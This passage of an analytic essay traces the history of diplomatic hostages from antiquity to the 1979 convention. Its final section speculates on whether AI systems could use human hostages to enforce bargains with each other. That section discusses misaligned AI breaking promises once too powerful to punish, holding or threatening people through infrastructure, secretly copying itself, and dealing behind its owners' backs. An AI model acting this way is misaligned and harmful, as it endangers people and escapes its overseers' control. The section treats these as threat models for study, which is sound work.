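Some holders sent the hostages home and fought the giver instead. In 389 BC the Greek city of Rhegium, in southern Italy, agreed to help cover the expenses of the Italian campaigns of Dionysius I, the ruler of Syracuse. The next year he demanded supplies, either to provoke the city into a breach or to use up its stores before a siege. When the Rhegians eventually refused, he returned their hostages and attacked. Walker suggests that Dionysius may have wanted to look generous, to have grateful friends inside the city, or simply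 to give the Rhegians more people to feed.

A strong holder did not need to harm the hostages, because he could punish the people who had broken the agreement. In a speech that Livy probably composed, the Roman general Scipio tells the Spaniards that if they revolt, he will take revenge on the rebels rather than on innocent hostages.

Peoples who had given hostages to Rome sometimes tried to get them back by capturing Romans. The Boii of northern Italy seized three Roman land commissioners in 218 BC and offered to trade them for their hostages. Rome refused, and the two commissioners who survived spent sixteen years in captivity. When the Veneti of Gaul tried the same thing in 56 BC, Caesar killed their leading men and sold the rest of the people into slavery.

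Weaker or more distant holders sometimes did nothing. The future Philip II of Macedon ran away from Thebes after three years, and the Thebans apparently did not pursue the matter. Agathocles, a later ruler of Syracuse, kept Bruttian hostages under guard at a garrison in Italy. The Bruttians overwhelmed the garrison and recovered their people, and he took no further action.

Sometimes the holder was accused of breaking the agreement, and the giver had no way to enforce the clause entitling it to its hostages. In the 150s BC the Greek town of Oropus gave hostages to Athens on condition that Athens return them if it violated the terms. Athenian settlers then injured some of the townspeople, and Oropus asked for its hostages back. Athens replied that it was not responsible for the settlers' actions. No court could settle the question, so the Oropians bribed an official of the Achaean League to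 take their side. The quarrel added to the tensions that led to the Greek revolt against Rome.

### Why holders seldom killed

The holder's reasons for and against carrying out the threat can be set against one another. Let V be what the living hostage is still worth to him, C what killing the hostage would cost him in guilt, disgrace and new enemies, and D what a reputation for carrying out threats would gain him in later bargains. A holder who weighs only these things kills the hostage if

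D > V + C.

V was usually substantial. The French at Rouen, Spain in 1526 and Marcellus in Spain all held people they could ransom, trade or at least keep in reserve. At Acre, however, Richard wanted to leave. He would have had to feed thousands of enemy soldiers and guard them with troops he needed elsewhere, so V was probably negative for most of the prisoners.

Besides a bad conscience, C included the loss of the holder's leverage, since a giver whose son is dead no longer has a reason to hold back. This could happen even if the hostage was not killed, as in an example from Olsson's research described by Science Norway. The Norwegian king Olaf took the son of Sigurd, earl of Orkney, to make the earl obey him. The boy died soon after he reached Norway, and Sigurd no longer felt bound to follow Olaf's orders. Deliberate killing also causes anger, as the Romans discovered at Tarentum. Walker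 suspects that this resentment could outweigh the fear an execution inspired in others. She thinks imprisonment was often the more sensible choice, since it showed that the holder was serious and kept the hostages available for later negotiations.

D was the only term in favour of killing, and it was the most uncertain. It depended on future agreements that the holder might never make, with people who might never hear what he had done. It should have been greatest for a holder who had many other hostages and many nervous allies watching. Sertorius fits this description. Ruadri fits it less closely, though he had already given one warning and would have looked foolish giving another. Rome after 149 BC does not fit, because anyone who heard about the destruction of Carthage would know that Rome was dangerous, whether or not it killed the 300 hostages.

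Sertorius killed some hostages and kept the rest. This divided his threat into parts, much as Schelling recommended, whether or not he planned it. The survivors were still valuable as hostages, and their families now had better evidence that he would kill them too. But there is little sign that this repaired his alliances.

King Stephen had other rebellious barons to deal with when he spared William Marshal in 1152, so D was not zero, but killing the boy would evidently have done him more harm than good. Beach Combing compares the case with that of the Italian countess Caterina Sforza, who, like William's father, told enemies threatening her children that she could make more. Her enemies also spared the children, and died soon afterwards. Her children had been captured rather than handed over under an agreement, but her reasoning was the same as William's father's. The two replies are so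 alike that chroniclers may have embellished them to make a better story.

Kosto found that breaches were common in the Middle Ages, so holders had plenty of occasions to kill hostages and mostly did not. The rarity of executions therefore cannot be explained by a threat so credible that it almost never had to be carried out. Givers could see that holders seldom carried out the threat, and this must have made breaking a promise easier.

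### Did hostages make agreements hold?

Walker argues in *Conclusion* that taking hostages must have worked, because the practice could not otherwise have survived for so many centuries among so many peoples. She adds that custom alone would not have kept it going, given the effort and expense of choosing and maintaining hostages. But if Thijs is right that hostages also served other purposes, the practice could have lasted even if they often failed to keep anyone loyal.

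Walker counts a revolt in some 35 of her 218 cases, or 16.1 percent. For Caesar's campaigns in Gaul, where the evidence is much fuller, the share is about 27.1 percent. She concludes that hostages prevented revolt in at least 70 percent of cases.

The 16.1 percent failure rate for the whole ancient record is probably too low, because the rate rises where the sources improve. It also combines agreements that had little time to fail, such as safe conduct for one afternoon, with agreements that had a great deal, such as a fifty-year peace. As Walker accepts, the hostages were not necessarily the reason an agreement had no recorded revolt. Carthage put up with its neighbour's attacks for decades while Rome held Carthaginian hostages, but it may have been patient because it was weak or did not want another war.

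The argument requires a comparison with agreements that had no hostages, which Walker's count does not provide. Kosto's finding that breaches were common in the Middle Ages does not show how common they were when nobody gave hostages.

Even a complete count of broken agreements might mislead, because rulers had most reason to demand hostages from people they distrusted. Suppose a ruler makes a hundred agreements with partners he trusts and takes no hostages, and ten of them break their word. He makes another hundred with partners he distrusts and takes hostages. Thirty of these break their word, but fifty would have done so without the hostages. A historian comparing the two groups would find three times as many breaches where there were hostages, and might conclude that hostages were useless or harmful, although they had prevented twenty breaches.

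The bias can also run the other way. Most ancient hostage-givers had just lost a war, and a people that has lost its army is unlikely to rebel the next year, with or without hostages. There is no good way to tell which bias is larger.

Better evidence comes from what givers did before they broke an agreement. In 441 or 440 BC, Samians who opposed Athens stole back the hostages the Athenians were holding on the island of Lemnos, and only then rebelled openly. In 313 BC Asander, the governor of Caria in what is now south-western Turkey, regretted a deal with the general Antigonus for which he had given his brother as a hostage. He got his brother out of custody before asking Antigonus's rivals for help. After the murder of Julius Caesar, the Judaean leader Malichus planned a revolt and began by trying to smuggle his son, a hostage, out of Tyre. His enemy Herod told the authorities, and Roman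 officers killed Malichus.

These rescues were dangerous, so the hostages' safety must have mattered to the people who attempted them. They also show a weakness missing from the formula for a believable promise: a giver who can steal the hostage back has nothing to lose by breaking the promise. Pericles, who led the Athenian campaign, besieged Samos and took hostages again once it surrendered. Walker lists several conquerors who did the same after a failed revolt. They apparently still thought hostages were worth having, though they may also have been following custom.

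Walker also finds at least seven cases in which an ancient author says that fear for hostages restrained someone. In 396 BC the Carthaginian general Himilco invited the Campanian soldiers settled at Aetna, in Sicily, to revolt against Syracuse. They declined because Syracuse held hostages from them. The peoples of Spain turned against Carthage in 217 and 209 BC only after Carthage had lost their hostages.

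Some of the other cases are weaker. Cotys of Thrace told the Senate that he had helped Perseus of Macedon only because Perseus held his son. He had just backed the losing side and needed an excuse, and the senators answered that giving the hostages was itself an offence. Tarentum stayed loyal to Rome until Rome executed its hostages, which Walker counts as a success for the system. But before the city revolted, a Tarentine envoy had encouraged the hostages to escape, so some Tarentines were probably already thinking of changing sides, and Hannibal's army was in Italy.

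A party that had given hostages could also make itself less vulnerable to threats against them. Aeneas Tacticus, a Greek who wrote on the defence of cities in the fourth century BC, gave advice for a city whose hostages were held by a besieging army. He recommended sending the hostages' parents and close relatives away, or at least keeping them out of important posts, so that they would not betray the city to save the hostages from being killed before their eyes. His advice implies that besiegers sometimes killed hostages in front of the walls, although the surviving histories record very few such killings.

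The clearest example of how hostages could be used to influence their tribes is from 52 BC, when the Aedui seized the hostages Caesar was holding at Noviodunum. He had taken them to keep Gaul obedient. The Aedui threatened to punish them, and other tribes that had been hesitating to join the revolt against Caesar then did so. Caesar is the source for this, and he had strong reason to make the Aedui look brutal.

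## Why rulers stopped exchanging hostages

### Two peers for an island

Rulers still used hostages in a major European peace in 1748, when Britain and France ended the War of the Austrian Succession by agreeing to return what they had captured. They had meant to do so at the same time, but distance made that impossible. The *Treaty of Aix la Chapelle* gave France six weeks to leave the Low Countries, but nobody could say how long Britain would need to hand over Cape Breton, an island off the Atlantic coast of Canada with an important French fortress. France would have given up its gains long before it recovered its losses, so George II of Britain promised to send two people of rank to stay in France until reliable news arrived that Britain had returned the island and its other overseas conquests.

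France also had to return a distant possession, Madras in India, but gave no hostages for it. The British public noticed the difference, and a satirical etching of December 1748, *The Earl of Sussex and Lord Cathcart stand within an embattled enclosure* (Wellcome Collection), shows the two hostages in a sort of prison yard while a man asks a Frenchman where the hostages are for Fort St George, the fort at Madras.

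*‘Persons of Rank and Distinction’* (Eagles 2018) describes the government's trouble finding anyone to send. One newspaper correspondent thought the negotiators should go themselves. Others feared that sending a peer would infringe the privileges of Parliament or even break the law. The duke of Richmond suggested to the duke of Newcastle, one of the ministers responsible, that a couple of Scottish peers might not be sorry to go. The government chose two noblemen who were technically not members of Parliament. The earl of Sussex was still too young to take his seat, and Lord Cathcart was a Scottish peer whom the other Scottish peers had not yet elected to the House of Lords. Cathcart had volunteered, according to a catalogue entry at The National Archives.

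The two men enjoyed themselves, dining privately with Louis XV and pressing their government for more supplies for their parties. Their main difficulty was avoiding Charles Edward Stuart, the exiled claimant to the British throne, who often appeared in Parisian society. At the end of August 1749 the French announced that they were satisfied, but Sussex and Cathcart stayed on as free men and returned to London at the end of October.

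Britain returned Cape Breton, but it is unlikely to have done so mainly for the hostages' sake, since it had chosen them partly because their absence would make no difference to Parliament. France had insisted on hostages of high rank and got them, but they gave it little leverage over the people who made British policy.

### The sons of Tipu Sultan

In February 1792 a British army under Lord Cornwallis, the governor-general of India, was besieging Tipu Sultan, the ruler of Mysore, in his capital, Seringapatam. Cornwallis reported in a letter printed in The Gazette, the British government's official newspaper, that Tipu, the British and their allies had agreed preliminary terms on the night of 23 February. Cornwallis stopped the fighting the next day at Tipu's request, although the hostages did not arrive until the 26th.

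The hostages were two of Tipu's sons, Abdul Khaliq and Muiz-ud-din, aged ten and eight according to The British Empire Library. They rode out of the city on elephants, and the British received them with a 21-gun salute. Notes on Indian History's *The Hostage Princes* (2019) adds that Cornwallis embraced them and gave them firearms, and that the next morning Tipu had a salute fired from the fort to show he was pleased with their reception. The boys kept their own guards, and a battalion of Indian soldiers in British service also guarded them.

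The treaty article on the hostages, quoted in the blog post *3.25 Lord Cornwallis Receiving the Sons of Tipu as Hostages* (2013), required Tipu to pay the agreed sum in three instalments no more than four months apart, give up half his country and release his prisoners. The British were then to send his sons home immediately.

According to *Return of Mysorean Hostage Princes to Srirangapatna* (Notes on Indian History, 2019), Tipu Sultan paid punctually, but his sons' return was held up by a dispute over some villages that the Nizam of Hyderabad, a British ally, claimed under the treaty. The boys left Madras only on 27 February 1794. If the last instalment came on time, in about the spring of 1793, the dispute delayed them by most of a year. A ruler who gives hostages can keep his promise and still not get them back on time, and here the British, who held the boys, decided whether the terms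 had been met.

Cornwallis had much more leverage over Mysore than Louis XV had over Britain, because Tipu made Mysore's decisions and the hostages were his sons. This fits Walker's observation that ancient holders needed few hostages from a king and many from a council. Tipu kept the terms, but he had just lost half his country and may have had little choice. War broke out again in 1799, when the British took Seringapatam, killed Tipu and captured the two princes a second time.

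### Whose life was it to pledge?

By then, European jurists had been arguing for more than a century and a half that a holder had no right to kill a hostage for somebody else's breach. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius published his treatise on the law of war and peace in 1625. In the chapter *On the Right of Killing an Enemy in Lawful War*, he accepts that by the custom of nations a victor could kill hostages, including people whom others had handed over, but only in the sense that nobody would punish the killer. One of his examples is the 250 hostages whom the Thessalians massacred. He quotes Cicero's complaint that people call a thing lawful when they mean only that someone can get away with it.

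In another chapter, *The Right of Killing Enemies, in Just War*, Grotius considers whether killing a hostage is right. He says nobody may deliberately kill another person except to punish a crime that deserves death, or to protect life or property when there is no other way. Under this rule, it is wrong to kill a hostage who has committed no such crime and threatens nobody.

The best defence of the old practice was that the hostage had consented. If people own their lives as they own their goods, they can give the state the right to stake those lives on a treaty. Grotius replies that God gave human beings dominion over the earth but kept the right to dispose of human life for himself. So nobody can sign away the right to his own life or to anyone else's, and a threat to kill a hostage rests on a pledge that the giver had no power to make.

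This argument depends on the theological claim that people do not own their lives. Someone who rejects that claim could accept the execution of an adult who volunteered and understood the risk. Even then, it is hard to see how an eight-year-old could have consented, or why his father's consent should count as his.

The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, in *The Law of Nations* (1758), reached the same conclusion by treating hostageship as a contract. A state can pledge jewels, a town or a person, and the holder's rights depend on what the state has pledged. A state that gives a hostage, Vattel says, pledges only the hostage's liberty. If it breaks the agreement, the hostage becomes a prisoner, whom the holder may keep for life but may not kill. Vattel calls the older practice of killing hostages an inhuman cruelty based on an error about who owns a life.

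It follows that the holder may guard hostages but not mistreat them, and must release them as soon as the giver has kept the promise. He may not keep them to enforce another claim, as Grotius had thought he could. Vattel's example is Duke Albert of Austria, who in 1353 made new demands and kept Zurich's hostages even though the city had accepted an unjust arbitration. The giver pays for the hostages' upkeep, and a giver who breaks its word wrongs the hostages as well as the holder. If the agreement was personal to two rulers, the hostages go free when either ruler dies. By that rule, Cnut may have had no claim on the English hostages he mutilated in 1014, since they had been given to his father.

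Vattel's view weakens the threat, but the mildness he recommends weakens it more than his ban on killing does. The giver in the earlier example would gain 6 by breaking its promise, and counts a son's death as a loss of 40 and his long detention as a loss of 15. If the chance of death is 0.1 and the chance of detention is 0.7, the expected loss is 4 + 10.5 = 14.5. If the holder detains the son instead of killing him, the chance of detention rises to 0.8 and the expected loss is 0.8 × 15 = 12, which is still twice the gain from breaking the promise.

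However, Vattel also says that a generous prince would not use his right to keep an innocent person in captivity. If a holder follows this advice half the time, the expected loss falls to 6, and the promise is no longer safe. The figures are invented, but the order of the effects is probably right, because holders had seldom killed hostages anyway. Vattel was pleased that the European nations of his day relied on their hostages' word of honour, and gave the two British noblemen in Paris as his example. The loss to their government from a captivity like theirs would have been far below 15.

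### Guarantors, land and credit

Vattel discusses hostages at the end of a chapter on ways to secure a treaty, after several alternatives. One is a guarantor, a powerful state that promises to make the parties keep the agreement, by force if necessary. A guarantor may act only if one of the parties asks, and it does not have to help a party that can obtain justice by itself. It may also examine a complaint and refuse to help if it finds the complaint unjust.

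These limits stop a guarantor from meddling, but a guarantor that doesn't want to fight can also use them as an excuse. France had guaranteed the Pragmatic Sanction, by which the emperor Charles VI left his lands to his daughter Maria Theresa. It then supported her Bavarian rival, arguing that the guarantee could not override other people's rights. Vattel accepts the principle but leaves open whether France applied it fairly. In 1748 the powers that had guaranteed the Pragmatic Sanction renewed their promise, and every party to the peace guaranteed the whole treaty. A guarantee protects a weak state only if the guarantor can be trusted, so it shifts the commitment problem to the guarantor.

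For debts, Vattel preferred a surety, who had to pay if the debtor did not, whereas a guarantor only had to do its best. Rulers also pledged valuables. Poland, for example, once pledged a crown and other jewels to Prussia.

Land was a more substantial security. A state could mortgage a province by deed or give the creditor possession of it, sometimes with its revenues in place of interest. The house of Savoy mortgaged Vaud, now in western Switzerland, to the cantons of Bern and Fribourg. When Savoy did not pay, the cantons took the territory by force, and they still held it when Vattel wrote.

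Unlike a hostage, a province does not grow old or run away, and its taxes can repay the creditor if the debtor defaults. But those taxes also tempt the creditor to keep the province. Vattel warns that ambitious rulers find a thousand pretexts for holding on to a useful town, and thinks it very imprudent to give one as security. This risk is Williamson's expropriation hazard, and it was smaller when the security was a prince's younger son.

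By the nineteenth century, victors normally occupied land as security. Under the Treaty of Frankfurt in 1871, Prussian troops occupied several departments of northern France until the French paid for the war. Herrmann and Palmieri point out that people in occupied regions saw themselves as hostages. On that view, the practice had expanded rather than ended, from a few noblemen to whole populations who had no rank to protect them.

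Princes held as hostages had also linked ruling families and given each some knowledge of the other, and resident ambassadors could do this without being confined. Vattel noticed that Sussex and Cathcart lived in France more like ministers of their nation than like hostages. But an ambassador is poor collateral, because a government that breaks a treaty can call him home.

Credit could make some hostages unnecessary. A defeated state that can borrow enough money can pay the victor at once, leaving no promise to secure. Tipu paid in instalments and had to give up his sons as hostages in the meantime.

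### Which explanation fits

Kosto's *Hostages in the Middle Ages* gives strong reason to doubt that better finance and written law fully explain why rulers stopped exchanging hostages. From the eleventh century, people found more uses for hostages even as law and finance were spreading. If finance and law did replace hostages, the change took several hundred years.

Herrmann and Palmieri give a political explanation. When a few people held a state's sovereignty, both sides recognised the special value of a king's son. In a nation-state, sovereignty belongs to all citizens, who are equal in theory, so no individual is valuable enough to secure a treaty. They add that war became fiercer from the French Revolution onward, until enemies no longer had the mutual respect that giving hostages required.

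The argument about sovereignty fits both late cases, since holding two children could plausibly restrain a sultan, but holding two noblemen could not restrain a country with a parliament and a hostile press. The argument about fiercer war is weaker, because Rome and Carthage fought as fiercely as anyone and Carthage still gave hostages.

The French Revolution also comes rather late to explain the decline. Hostages already embarrassed British ministers in 1748, and Kosto dates the decline to the early modern era, roughly 1500 to 1800. If hostageship rested on ties among the elite, as he argues for the early Middle Ages, it would have weakened as government came to depend less on a few families, even where kings still ruled. That would explain why the change was gradual and why no single invention caused it, but this explanation is hard to test.

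The jurists probably followed the change more than they caused it. Vattel could cite the comfortable treatment of the hostages of 1748 as evidence of what civilised nations already did. His book may have made harsher treatment more shameful, but fear of disgrace had restrained those who held hostages long before anyone wrote a treatise about it.

European states seem to have stopped giving hostages before they stopped accepting them. Herrmann and Palmieri find the few later cases in colonial history. In 1861, for instance, the leaders of Haute-Casamance, in what is now Senegal, gave France four of their sons as surety for a peace treaty. This fits the political explanation, since the French were again dealing with leaders whose own sons were at stake. It also fits the simpler explanation that powerful states kept demanding hostages from anyone too weak to refuse.

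### How hostage-taking became a crime

In 1863 the American lawyer Francis Lieber wrote a code for the Union army in the Civil War. It defined a hostage as a person accepted as a pledge for an agreement between warring sides, and Lieber added that "hostages are rare in the present age." Seizing people as hostages without any agreement soon became much more common. In 1871 the rebel government of Paris, known as the Commune, held 74 people and threatened to shoot them if its enemies executed prisoners. It killed six of them, including the archbishop of Paris. The German army made hostages ride with its convoys in the war of 1870–71 to deter attacks, and the British copied the method on trains in the Boer War. In March 1944 German troops shot more than three hundred Italians at the Ardeatine Caves near Rome in reprisal for an attack on their men.

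In these cases nobody had promised anything on the victims' behalf, so nobody could save them by keeping a promise. An occupying army might kill a shopkeeper for an attack by a stranger in the next town. This was cruel and also a poor deterrent, since whoever planned the attack might not care about the shopkeeper.

Even so, international law did not yet forbid hostage-taking outright. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried the German field marshal Wilhelm List and other commanders in the Hostages Trial. Herrmann and Palmieri cite the case as evidence that, before 1949, the law still allowed an army to take hostages, especially for a military advantage. The law on this subject had changed little since Grotius, more than three hundred years earlier, distinguished what is right from what goes unpunished.

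The Geneva Conventions of 1949 prohibited hostage-taking but did not define "hostage". The fourth convention, which protects civilians in war, lists hostage-taking as a grave breach, so states must prosecute or extradite suspects.

The International Convention Against the Taking of Hostages of 1979 defines the offender as someone who detains and threatens a person in order to compel a third party to meet an explicit or implicit condition for release. The third party can be a state, an international organisation, a person or a group. The convention does not cover acts in armed conflict where the Geneva Conventions already require states to prosecute or extradite the offender.

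The definition was aimed at kidnappers and terrorists, but its wording is broad enough to describe much of premodern diplomacy. A threat of further detention is enough to meet it, even without a threat of death, so it covers the one threat that Vattel still allowed. It also makes no exception for hostages whose own family or government agreed to the arrangement. Read literally, it would apply to Tipu's sons, two children whom Cornwallis detained and would release only if their father paid. The salutes their captors fired for them would make no difference. Sussex and Cathcart are less clear cases, because France relied on their word and it is debatable whether it was detaining them at all.

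### Hostages for the nuclear age

In a series of papers beginning in 1982, three years after the convention, the American anthropologist J. Kenneth Smail of Kenyon College argued that the United States and the Soviet Union should exchange hostages to make nuclear war less likely. In the titles, he calls the exchange non-violent and presents it as a way to combine deterrence with confidence-building. By 1988 he was writing about "peace hostage volunteers". In *The Giving of Hostages*, Smail (2016) complains that modern usage has distorted the word "hostage", and he describes hostages in the older sense as "emissaries of trust".

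The proposal avoids two problems with the old practice. The holder of a premodern hostage had to carry out the threat himself, and usually did not want to, whereas a Soviet missile attack would have killed Soviet citizens living in American cities without any American decision. Volunteers would also have chosen the risk, which Tipu's sons did not. Grotius would still have objected, since he thought that nobody could sign away their own life, but a volunteer who accepts a danger has not given anyone permission to kill them.

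Smail argued for his proposal in academic journals and in an interview on BBC Radio Scotland in 1987, but neither government adopted it. Schelling's earlier idea of exchanging kindergarten children had already faced the main difficulties with such a plan. Americans could not be sure it would restrain the Soviet leaders, and undefended cities already served as hostages.

Smail would presumably answer the second point by saying that volunteers living abroad might build some trust, whereas missiles threaten people without bringing them into contact. But the trust would be between the volunteers and their hosts. Demetrius of Macedon had made many friends in Rome, and his father killed him partly because of them. As a deterrent, a few thousand volunteers would have added little to the millions of people already at risk, unless they included relatives of the few leaders who could order a launch.

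## Could human hostages enforce agreements between AI systems?

Smail wanted two governments to host each other's citizens. Suppose instead that one AI system makes a promise to another and hands over a group of people, whom it will lose if it breaks its word. There seems to be no published study or real case of such an arrangement. The nearest thing is a footnote in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book about the dangers of advanced AI. The page discusses how two very capable AI systems could come to trust each other. The footnote, which does not mention hostages, compares one method with two rulers sealing an alliance by marrying and having a child.

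Any answer therefore has to be inferred from the history of hostages, the trust game and research into related questions. The question covers only people given as hostages under an agreement. An AI system that seized people to make another system obey would be kidnapping them.

### Why two AI systems might not trust each other

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a model from political science in which two sides compete for a pot of resources and fighting would destroy part of it. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the pot, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the pot from fighting, so both do better with an even split. But if one side's chance of winning later rises to 90 percent, it can expect 0.72 from fighting and will no longer settle for half. The other side foresees this and may attack while the odds are still even.

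Goldstein expects such shifts in power to be common with AI systems. Their abilities grow with data and computing power, sometimes jump unexpectedly, and may grow faster once AI systems can improve themselves. He is writing about conflict between AI systems and humanity, but his model would also apply to two AI systems improving at different speeds. A hostage would help if the faster system valued the hostage more than the gain from reopening the bargain. That gain increases with the system's power, though, so a hostage valuable enough to secure the agreement this year might not be next year.

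*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes that courts enforce AI systems' promises, as they do many human ones. Salib and Goldstein describe humans and advanced AI systems as caught in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other first. They argue that if AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue, both sides would profit from a long series of ordinary trades and so have a reason to keep the peace. But a contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. Under present law, AI systems are property. Two of them that made a bargain behind their owners' backs could not go to court to enforce it, much like the Calabrian mafia and its cocaine suppliers.

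If Anyone Builds It gives a more basic reason to distrust misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their makers and users did not intend. Such a system probably would not keep promises out of honour, and it would have no practical reason to keep them once it was too powerful for anyone to punish. A weak system's promises also might not bind the stronger system it later became, much as adults rarely feel bound by what they promised at the age of four. Rome had a similar problem when it held Demetrius of Syria as security for his father, because he was no security for the cousin who later came to the throne.

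This argument is about promises to humans. According to the same page, two superintelligent systems, ones far more capable than any person, may find it easier to trust each other's promises, because they might be able to examine each other's workings and tell whether a promise would hold. The commitment problem may therefore be worst for systems powerful enough to make important deals but not yet able to examine each other this way.

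### The conditions for a binding hostage

In the trust game, a hostage deters its giver from cheating if (p − q)K > T − R, where K is the hostage's value to the giver, p and q are the chances of losing it after cheating and after keeping the promise, and T − R is the gain from cheating. All of these quantities depend on facts that are different for AI systems.

**The giver must value the people.** An AI system could meet this condition without feeling affection if it would give something up rather than lose them, either because its training made it protect people or because it needs them. Goldstein points out that AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory of their own, to explain why humans and AI systems might struggle to agree on limits to a war. This would also mean that an AI system has nobody who corresponds to a king's son. A Roman general knew roughly how fathers feel about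 their sons, but nobody has comparable experience with AI systems.

**The holder must control the people.** It has to be able to keep or harm them, and to stop the giver from taking them back, as the Samians took their hostages back from Lemnos. An AI system would need guards, robots or a building whose doors it controlled. It could also threaten people where they live, for example through a city's electricity supply. That would be closer to Schelling's undefended cities than to Antiochus's house in Rome. A king giving hostages had recognised authority over his family, but an AI system has none over anybody. It would have to persuade, pay, trick or force people to go, while governments tried to free them.

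**The holder must be able to see a breach.** A missed delivery is easy to notice, but a promise not to make secret copies of oneself, or not to train a stronger successor, is very hard to check. Current AI agents, which carry out tasks for users with little supervision, are not careful even about simple checks. *BazaarBench* (2026) simulates a market in which such agents trade second-hand goods. Across five models and 45 runs, the agents confirmed deals without the required evidence and made conflicting commitments. *Empty Commitments* (2026) deals with agents that promise things their set-up doesn't let them do. The threat of losing a hostage cannot prevent that kind of failure, so a giver acting in good faith is more likely to lose its hostages anyway.

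**The threat must be believable.** Pity and fear of disgrace held back many medieval holders, and an AI holder might have neither. It might also be able to bind itself in advance. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* considers how AI systems could surpass humans at making commitments, and gives the example of a driver in a game of chicken who visibly throws away the steering wheel. An AI holder might do the equivalent by leaving the hostages' fate to a program it could not stop. That would raise p well above its value for King Stephen. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that this ability can also make extortion easier and make it impossible to back down in a crisis.

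**The giver must expect the people back.** The program that punished a breach could also release the hostages automatically once the giver had fulfilled the agreement, which would lower q. Much would depend on whether the program could tell if the giver had fulfilled the agreement or breached it. If a person or system could override the program, the holder could still make new demands, as Duke Albert of Austria did with Zurich.

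### Four cases

The cases below use the earlier payoffs (4 with no deal, 10 for an honest giver and 16 for a cheat), so the giver gains 6 by cheating. The values of K, p and q are invented.

| Case | K | p | q | (p − q)K | Does the hostage bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither system values the people | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Only the giver values them | 20 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 14 | Yes |
| Both value them | 20 | 0.2 | 0 | 4 | No |
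| The giver needs them a great deal | 15 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 10.5 | Yes |
| The giver needs them less | 8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 5.6 | No |

If neither system values the people, hostages can't enforce the agreement, however ruthless the holder is, because the giver can cheat without losing anything it cares about. Two badly misaligned systems would probably be in this position, and they are also the least likely to have scruples about using people. The arrangement could still do harm if the holder mistook the hostages for real security, as investors did with small deposits in Bracht and Feltovich's experiment.

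A human hostage can work when the giver values the people and the holder doesn't. With these chances, the hostage has to be worth more than about 8.6 to the giver. It also has to be worth less than 60, or an honest giver would do better without a deal. A giver that cares how people fare also loses something as soon as they enter custody, even if the deal is kept. If that loss is 5 and K is 20, an honest giver expects 10 − 5 − 2 = 3 and refuses, since no deal gives it 4. An AI system that cared about people might therefore be the only kind that a human hostage could bind, and also the kind most reluctant to give one. The hostages would secure only the giver's promise, so the indifferent holder would need to give some other collateral. Otherwise the giver could be betrayed, as Jonathan Maccabaeus was.

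When both systems value the same people, the holder hurts itself by hurting them. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, a short analysis of when threats succeed, includes the condition that carrying out the threat must hurt the threatened party much more than the threatener. Here the harm is about equal, so the holder probably wouldn't carry out the threat, and p is low. The holder could instead threaten to keep the people. If the giver only wants them to be safe, it loses almost nothing, since they are safe where they are. But suppose it wants these particular people back, counts their absence as a loss of 8, and is 90 percent certain to lose them if it breaks its promise. The expected loss is then 7.2, and the promise holds. Two friendly royal families might have enforced an agreement in roughly this way. However, two AI systems with the same concern for the same people would also have less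 to fight about.

An AI system might not care about people at all and still need them to run its computers, pay for its electricity or protect it from being switched off. K then measures how much the system depends on people, and it falls as the system learns to do without them. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.1, the hostage no longer deters cheating once K drops below 8.6. Learning to do without people also makes the system more powerful and may increase what it can gain by cheating. If that gain doubles to 12, K has to be above 17, so the hostage may fail sooner than the fall in K alone suggests.

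Even when an AI system depends on people, it is also hard to find useful hostages among them. A system that needs an operator usually needs someone with the right skills rather than a particular person, so a holder would have to keep everyone who could do the job. Rome had a similar difficulty with councils, and took hostages from many families. AI systems also depend on the people who make chips and run power stations, but there are far too many of them to hold. An owner is easier to hold, but the system may be better off without its owner if that person is the only one who can switch it off.

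### Collateral other than people

Goldstein notes that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources. So even an AI system that is indifferent to people should mind losing money or computing power. Those resources are therefore better security than a human hostage when the holder does not know what the giver wants.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists escrow as one way that agents could commit themselves. In escrow, a third party keeps a payment until both sides have done what they agreed to do. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, describes systems in which a program holds the money and releases it when both parties confirm the deal, or when another AI agent has judged the goods. The judge is then the weak point, because a seller might bribe it, secretly control it, or flood the pool of judges with false identities. Premodern parties who left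 their hostages with a third state also had to trust the keeper.

Escrow also ties up resources. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) models a market in which sellers can lie about quality or back their claims with money in escrow. In theory, only honest sellers find staking money worthwhile, so buyers can identify them, and the total gain from each trade rises from 2 to 8. Sellers earn 16 a round instead of 9 if the stake comes from outside their production budget, but most of the advantage disappears if it comes out of that budget. An AI system that staked half its computers would likewise have to do without them until the deal ended.

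Whoever holds a money deposit is tempted to keep it, which is why Friedman's rice buyer left his eldest son instead. A program that destroyed the deposit after a breach would remove the temptation, though the wronged party would get no compensation. Reputation can also serve as collateral. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes it as an asset that agents can put at risk when they deal with strangers. But *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can start and delete AI agents at will, so an agent may have no lasting reputation to protect.

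Dividing the deal into stages reduces the need for collateral. If cheating on the whole deal would gain 6, cheating on one of twelve equal stages gains 0.5, and the cheat loses the remaining stages. In the last stage, however, a cheat has nothing left to lose. A party that expects cheating there has less reason to be honest in the stage before, and so on back to the first. A deposit worth a little more than 0.5 would solve this, whereas a single exchange would need one worth more than 6. Stages don't help if the deal depends on one indivisible act, such as handing over control of a weapon.

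AI systems could also let each other read how they will decide, which kings could not do. In a program equilibrium, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing a move, and neither player can do better by replacing its own program. If Anyone Builds It describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Researchers proved that two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages.

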